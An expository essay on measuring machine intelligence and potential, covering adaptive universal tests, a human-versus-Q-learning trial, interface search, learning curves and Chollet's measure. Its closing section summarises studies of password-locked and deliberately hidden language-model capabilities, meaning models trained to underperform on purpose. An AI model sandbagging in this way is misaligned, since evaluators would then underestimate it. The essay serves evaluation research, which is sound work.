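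Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010), in *Measuring universal intelligence*, designed a test for subjects about which the examiner knows nothing, not even whether they need a microsecond or an hour to act. If the problems are too hard or the time is too short, a clever subject does no better than one that acts at random. The test therefore starts with the easiest problems and very little time, and adjusts both as it goes:

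1. Set the complexity level ξ to 1 and the time slot τ to one microsecond.
2. Choose an environment with a complexity between ξ − 1 and ξ that the subject has not met before. If none is left, raise ξ by 1 and look again.
3. Let the subject interact with it for time τ, and record the average reward r, which lies between −1 and 1.
4. Change ξ to ξ + ξr/2, multiply τ by 1.5, and return to step 2.

The score is the average of all the values of r so far. The examiner can stop at any moment and still have an estimate, which improves with more time.

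At level 8, an average reward of 0.5 moves the subject up to level 10, and −0.5 moves it down to level 6. This rule also stops subjects from failing narrowly on purpose to collect high rewards on easier problems, which they could do if any failure, however slight, sent them back to those problems. A large drop in level requires a large negative reward, which counts towards the score.

The test uses only environments in which random behaviour earns zero on average and the subject's actions can still affect its rewards at every point. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe replace Kolmogorov complexity with a computable measure that counts an environment's response time as well as the length of its program.

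The time slot for each environment grows quickly. The first 35 environments take about three seconds altogether, while the 47th alone takes over two minutes. An hour is enough for 52 environments. A person who needs a second for each action can do nothing in the first 35, so if they average 0.6 in the other 17, their score is about 0.20. With a whole day they would get through 60 environments, and the same average after the first 35 would give them 0.25, so speed affects the score more in a shorter test.

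The longer slots also give a subject time to learn. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe regard rising rewards over more interactions as one of the clearest signs of intelligence. They never repeat an environment, so a subject cannot succeed by memorising one, though it can still carry useful habits from one to the next. But the final average does not measure how well the subject would do after a month of training.

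### A trial with humans and a learning algorithm

In *Comparing humans and AI agents* (2011), Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and colleagues gave a simplified version of the test to 20 people from a university department and to Q-learning, a standard algorithm that keeps a running estimate of how much reward each action will bring in each situation. This version did not adapt to the subject or account for speed.

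Each test had seven exercises, set in spaces of three to nine connected cells. Two other agents, Good and Evil, moved between the cells in a repeating pattern. Good left positive rewards and Evil left negative ones, but neutral symbols stood for both agents, so subjects had to work out which was which and predict where Good would go next. Subjects had 20 steps in the smallest space and 80 in the largest, for a total of 350. The researchers expected a person to take about 20 minutes. The algorithm was given the same exercises through a different interface.

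| | Humans | Q-learning |
|---|---|---|
| Mean reward | 0.237 | 0.259 |
| Standard deviation | 0.150 | 0.122 |
| Correlation between complexity and reward | −0.257 | −0.444 |

The difference between the means was not statistically significant (P = 0.506). Both correlations were significant. Humans and Q-learning both earned less when the patterns were more complex, so the test did measure something. But Insa-Cabrera and colleagues did not consider Q-learning very intelligent, and they concluded that the test had failed to capture the real difference between it and humans.

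They had helped the algorithm by tuning its two main settings. They tried 400 combinations in 1,000 sessions each, with episodes of 10,000 steps, for a total of at least four billion steps of practice for a 350-step test. The chosen settings suited this type of exercise but contained no knowledge of any particular one. The humans had a lifetime of other experience, but little of it was useful here.

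In *The ANYNT Project Intelligence Test Λone* (2012), Insa-Cabrera, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues gave further reasons. The environments were simple enough for Q-learning to represent every situation separately, and they contained no noise. Good and Evil never reacted to the subject, so social skill did not help. The exercises were also independent, so people could not use what they had learned in one to solve the next. This independence matters most for potential, because people become able to do new things by building on earlier lessons. The 2011 paper had already called for environments that reward this gradual accumulation of knowledge.

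### The best score over all interfaces

In their paper on universal tests, Dowe and Hernández-Orallo say the trial's results show that the test did not measure intelligence properly, but do not show that it wasn't universal. They call a test universal if the task stays exactly the same for every subject while the interface changes to suit each one. A fair interface neither adds information about the task nor hides any. For example, the trial's exercises could appear as a string of characters or as coloured squares. Both contain the same information, but people would typically score much better with the squares.

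The examiner must therefore look for the interface that suits the subject best. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo write the result as

U(π, M, Θ) = max over θ in Θ of lim (τ → ∞) Υ(π, M, θ, τ)

As before, Υ is the score of agent π on the tasks M in a test of length τ with settings θ. Θ is the set of settings the examiner may use. The limit means the test at each setting continues forever, and the maximum means only the best setting counts. If π would score 0.3 when numbers flash by and 0.8 when they stay on the screen, U is 0.8.

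No examiner can try every setting, so the search usually gives too low a figure. An examiner who tries only the fast display will report 0.3, and even one who finds the slow display cannot rule out another setting that would give 0.9. In its older psychological sense, "potential intelligence" referred to this shortfall.

Short tests can also overestimate potential. If a subject's true score is 0.5 at each of 20 settings, and chance shifts each measured score by about 0.1, the highest of the 20 will be about 0.69 on average. Infinitely long tests would remove this error. In practice, the examiner can retest the subject at the setting with the highest score and ignore the earlier result.

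Dowe and Hernández-Orallo worry more about another cause of overestimation. A long search for the right interface may train the subject, and then the test "mixes actual and potential intelligence". In the extreme case, the questions could happen to form a training sequence that makes a universal machine intelligent. If a score rises from 0.3 at the first setting to 0.8 at the fortieth, the cause could be a better interface, learning during the test, or both.

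Hernández-Orallo and Dowe propose resetting the agent before each round, which is possible for some artificial agents. Suppose an agent's score rises from 0.3 to 0.8 by the fortieth setting. If a fresh copy also scores 0.8 at that setting, the whole gain came from the interface, and if it scores 0.3, the whole gain came from training. If it scores 0.6, the better interface added 0.3 and training added 0.2. Nobody can reset a person or a chimpanzee, so an examiner would have to compare groups with different training, which gives an average effect for the group but not the potential of any one member.

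### Estimating potential

Resetting can also help measure potential. An examiner could use fresh copies of a machine to find a good interface, then train one copy in an environment drawn at random from the assumed distribution and test it with the same interface. Repeating this with new copies gives an estimate of how likely the machine is to attain the ability in the time allowed. If 75 of 100 copies pass, the estimated chance is 75%, with a margin of error of about 8.5 percentage points. Testing after different lengths of training would show how quickly the chance rises.

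This method works badly for rare successes. If none of 100 copies passes, the true chance of passing could still be nearly 3%. So the method could not distinguish a machine with no potential from one that would succeed with the right teacher, if only one environment in a thousand contains that teacher. An examiner who suspects such a teacher exists has to test the machine in that environment separately and multiply the result by the environment's assumed probability.

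Training hundreds of copies to the end can also take a lot of resources. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe call their own suggestions for measuring potential "some ideas" in both the 2013 article and the earlier technical report. The article cites two papers on learning curves, which plot performance against training. These papers are useful for judging the less demanding method of training a machine briefly and extrapolating.

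Shun-ichi Amari, Naotake Fujita and Shigeru Shinomoto classified learning curves in *Four Types of Learning Curves* (1992). In their analysis, a machine's error after t examples may eventually fall in proportion to 1/t², 1/t or 1/√t, or it may level off above zero. The outcome depends partly on whether the teacher's answers contain mistakes. Suppose three machines each have a 10% error rate after 100 examples. After 10,000 examples, the error rate is 0.1% for a machine on the 1/t curve, 1% for one on the 1/√t curve, and still about 9% for one whose curve levels off at 9%. A tester could not distinguish these machines from a single early score, but might be able to from several scores taken along the way.

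Animal learning gives less reason to trust extrapolation. In *The Learning Curve* (2004), Charles Gallistel, Stephen Fairhurst and Peter Balsam examined data from pigeons, rabbits, rats and mice. They found that the smooth curves familiar from textbooks come from averaging over groups. Individual animals often jumped from untrained to nearly full performance, each at a different time. Before the jump, an animal's curve is flat and looks the same as that of an animal that will never learn.

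Hernández-Orallo took up measurement again in "Cognitive Development and Potential", chapter 12 of *The Measure of All Minds*, where he writes that "the evaluation of development will be key". The chapter opens with a remark by Charles Spearman, the psychologist who proposed a general factor of intelligence, g. Spearman thought g behaved like an energy but saw good reason to replace this with "power", which is energy divided by time. Earlier in the book, Hernández-Orallo groups tasks into abilities at each level of difficulty. Here he suggests arranging abilities by development instead, and asks whether some lead to others. If they do, an examiner testing for the potential to acquire an ability could look for the abilities that come before it. A child who can count but not add is probably closer to adding than one who can do neither, although both would score zero on an addition test.

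### Chollet's measure of intelligence

François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the programming library Keras, also objected to judging machines by present skill. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he defined a system's intelligence as its efficiency in acquiring skills over a range of tasks, taking into account its prior knowledge, its experience and how hard it is to generalise from that experience. In simplified form, each task and course of training contributes

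generalisation difficulty / (prior knowledge + experience)

to the total. Generalisation difficulty is the share of a solution that the training examples do not already provide. Prior knowledge is the relevant information that the system starts with, and experience is the relevant information that it picks up during training. Chollet averages over possible courses of training, weighted by their probability, and over tasks, weighted by how much we value them.

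This has a lot in common with potential ability, since both concern what a system can become able to do and depend on the probabilities of different kinds of training. Chollet discusses Hernández-Orallo's wider work on AI evaluation, but he bases his definition on algorithmic information theory rather than on the 2013 article's account of potential.

Counting prior knowledge against a system can reverse a ranking. Suppose two systems reach the same level on a task with a generalisation difficulty of 0.4. The first starts with 0.1 units of prior knowledge and needs 0.3 units of experience, so Chollet's measure gives it 0.4/(0.1 + 0.3) = 1. The second starts with 0.6 and needs only 0.2, so it gets 0.4/(0.6 + 0.2) = 0.5. If both take in experience at the same rate, the second system acquires the ability sooner and so has greater potential for it, but it scores half as much because its designers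 built in more of its knowledge. A buyer who wants a trained machine by next month should prefer the second system, while a researcher who wants to know which design learns better should prefer the first.

The formula can't be applied exactly because it measures information by Kolmogorov complexity, which can't be computed. Estimating potential by trial avoids this problem, but it requires a machine that can be copied, a list of training environments and a budget.

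### Revealing an ability or creating it

People who test today's language models have to distinguish hidden abilities from new ones. A better prompt doesn't change a model's parameters, so any improvement in its score reflects what the model could already do under the right conditions. Fine-tuning, which is further training on selected examples, changes the parameters, so it may either bring out an existing ability or create a new one.

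Ryan Greenblatt, Fabien Roger and colleagues studied this in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024). They trained models to perform badly unless the prompt contained a password, so they knew the models had the ability. A few good demonstrations were often enough to restore it fully without the password. So if a handful of examples produces a large gain, the ability was probably already present, since so few examples could hardly have taught it from scratch.

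In *The Elicitation Game* (2025), Felix Hofstätter, Teun van der Weij and colleagues hid models' abilities more thoroughly. Prompting could still recover them on multiple-choice questions, but on a programming task only fine-tuning worked. An examiner who relied on prompts would have underestimated those models. Neither paper uses Hernández-Orallo and Dowe's definitions, but both deal with how testing a subject in the wrong conditions leads examiners to underestimate it. Fine-tuning also risks training a subject that the examiner is trying to test.

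Test conditions can also change which of two models looks better. Suppose one model scores 70% on a reasoning test in the standard setup and 100% in a setup adapted to it. The same model produced both scores, so the 30-point gap reflects the test conditions, not development. A second model that scores 80% in the standard setup beats the first model's 70% but not its 100%.

By the formula for a universal test, 100% is the better estimate of the first model's actual ability, provided the adapted setup reveals nothing about the tasks and does none of the reasoning. Neither score measures the model's potential. To measure that, an examiner would have to give copies of the model a fixed amount of further training and then test them on unfamiliar problems in the same setup as before. The problems would also have to be harder, because a test on which the model already scores 100% could not show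 any improvement.
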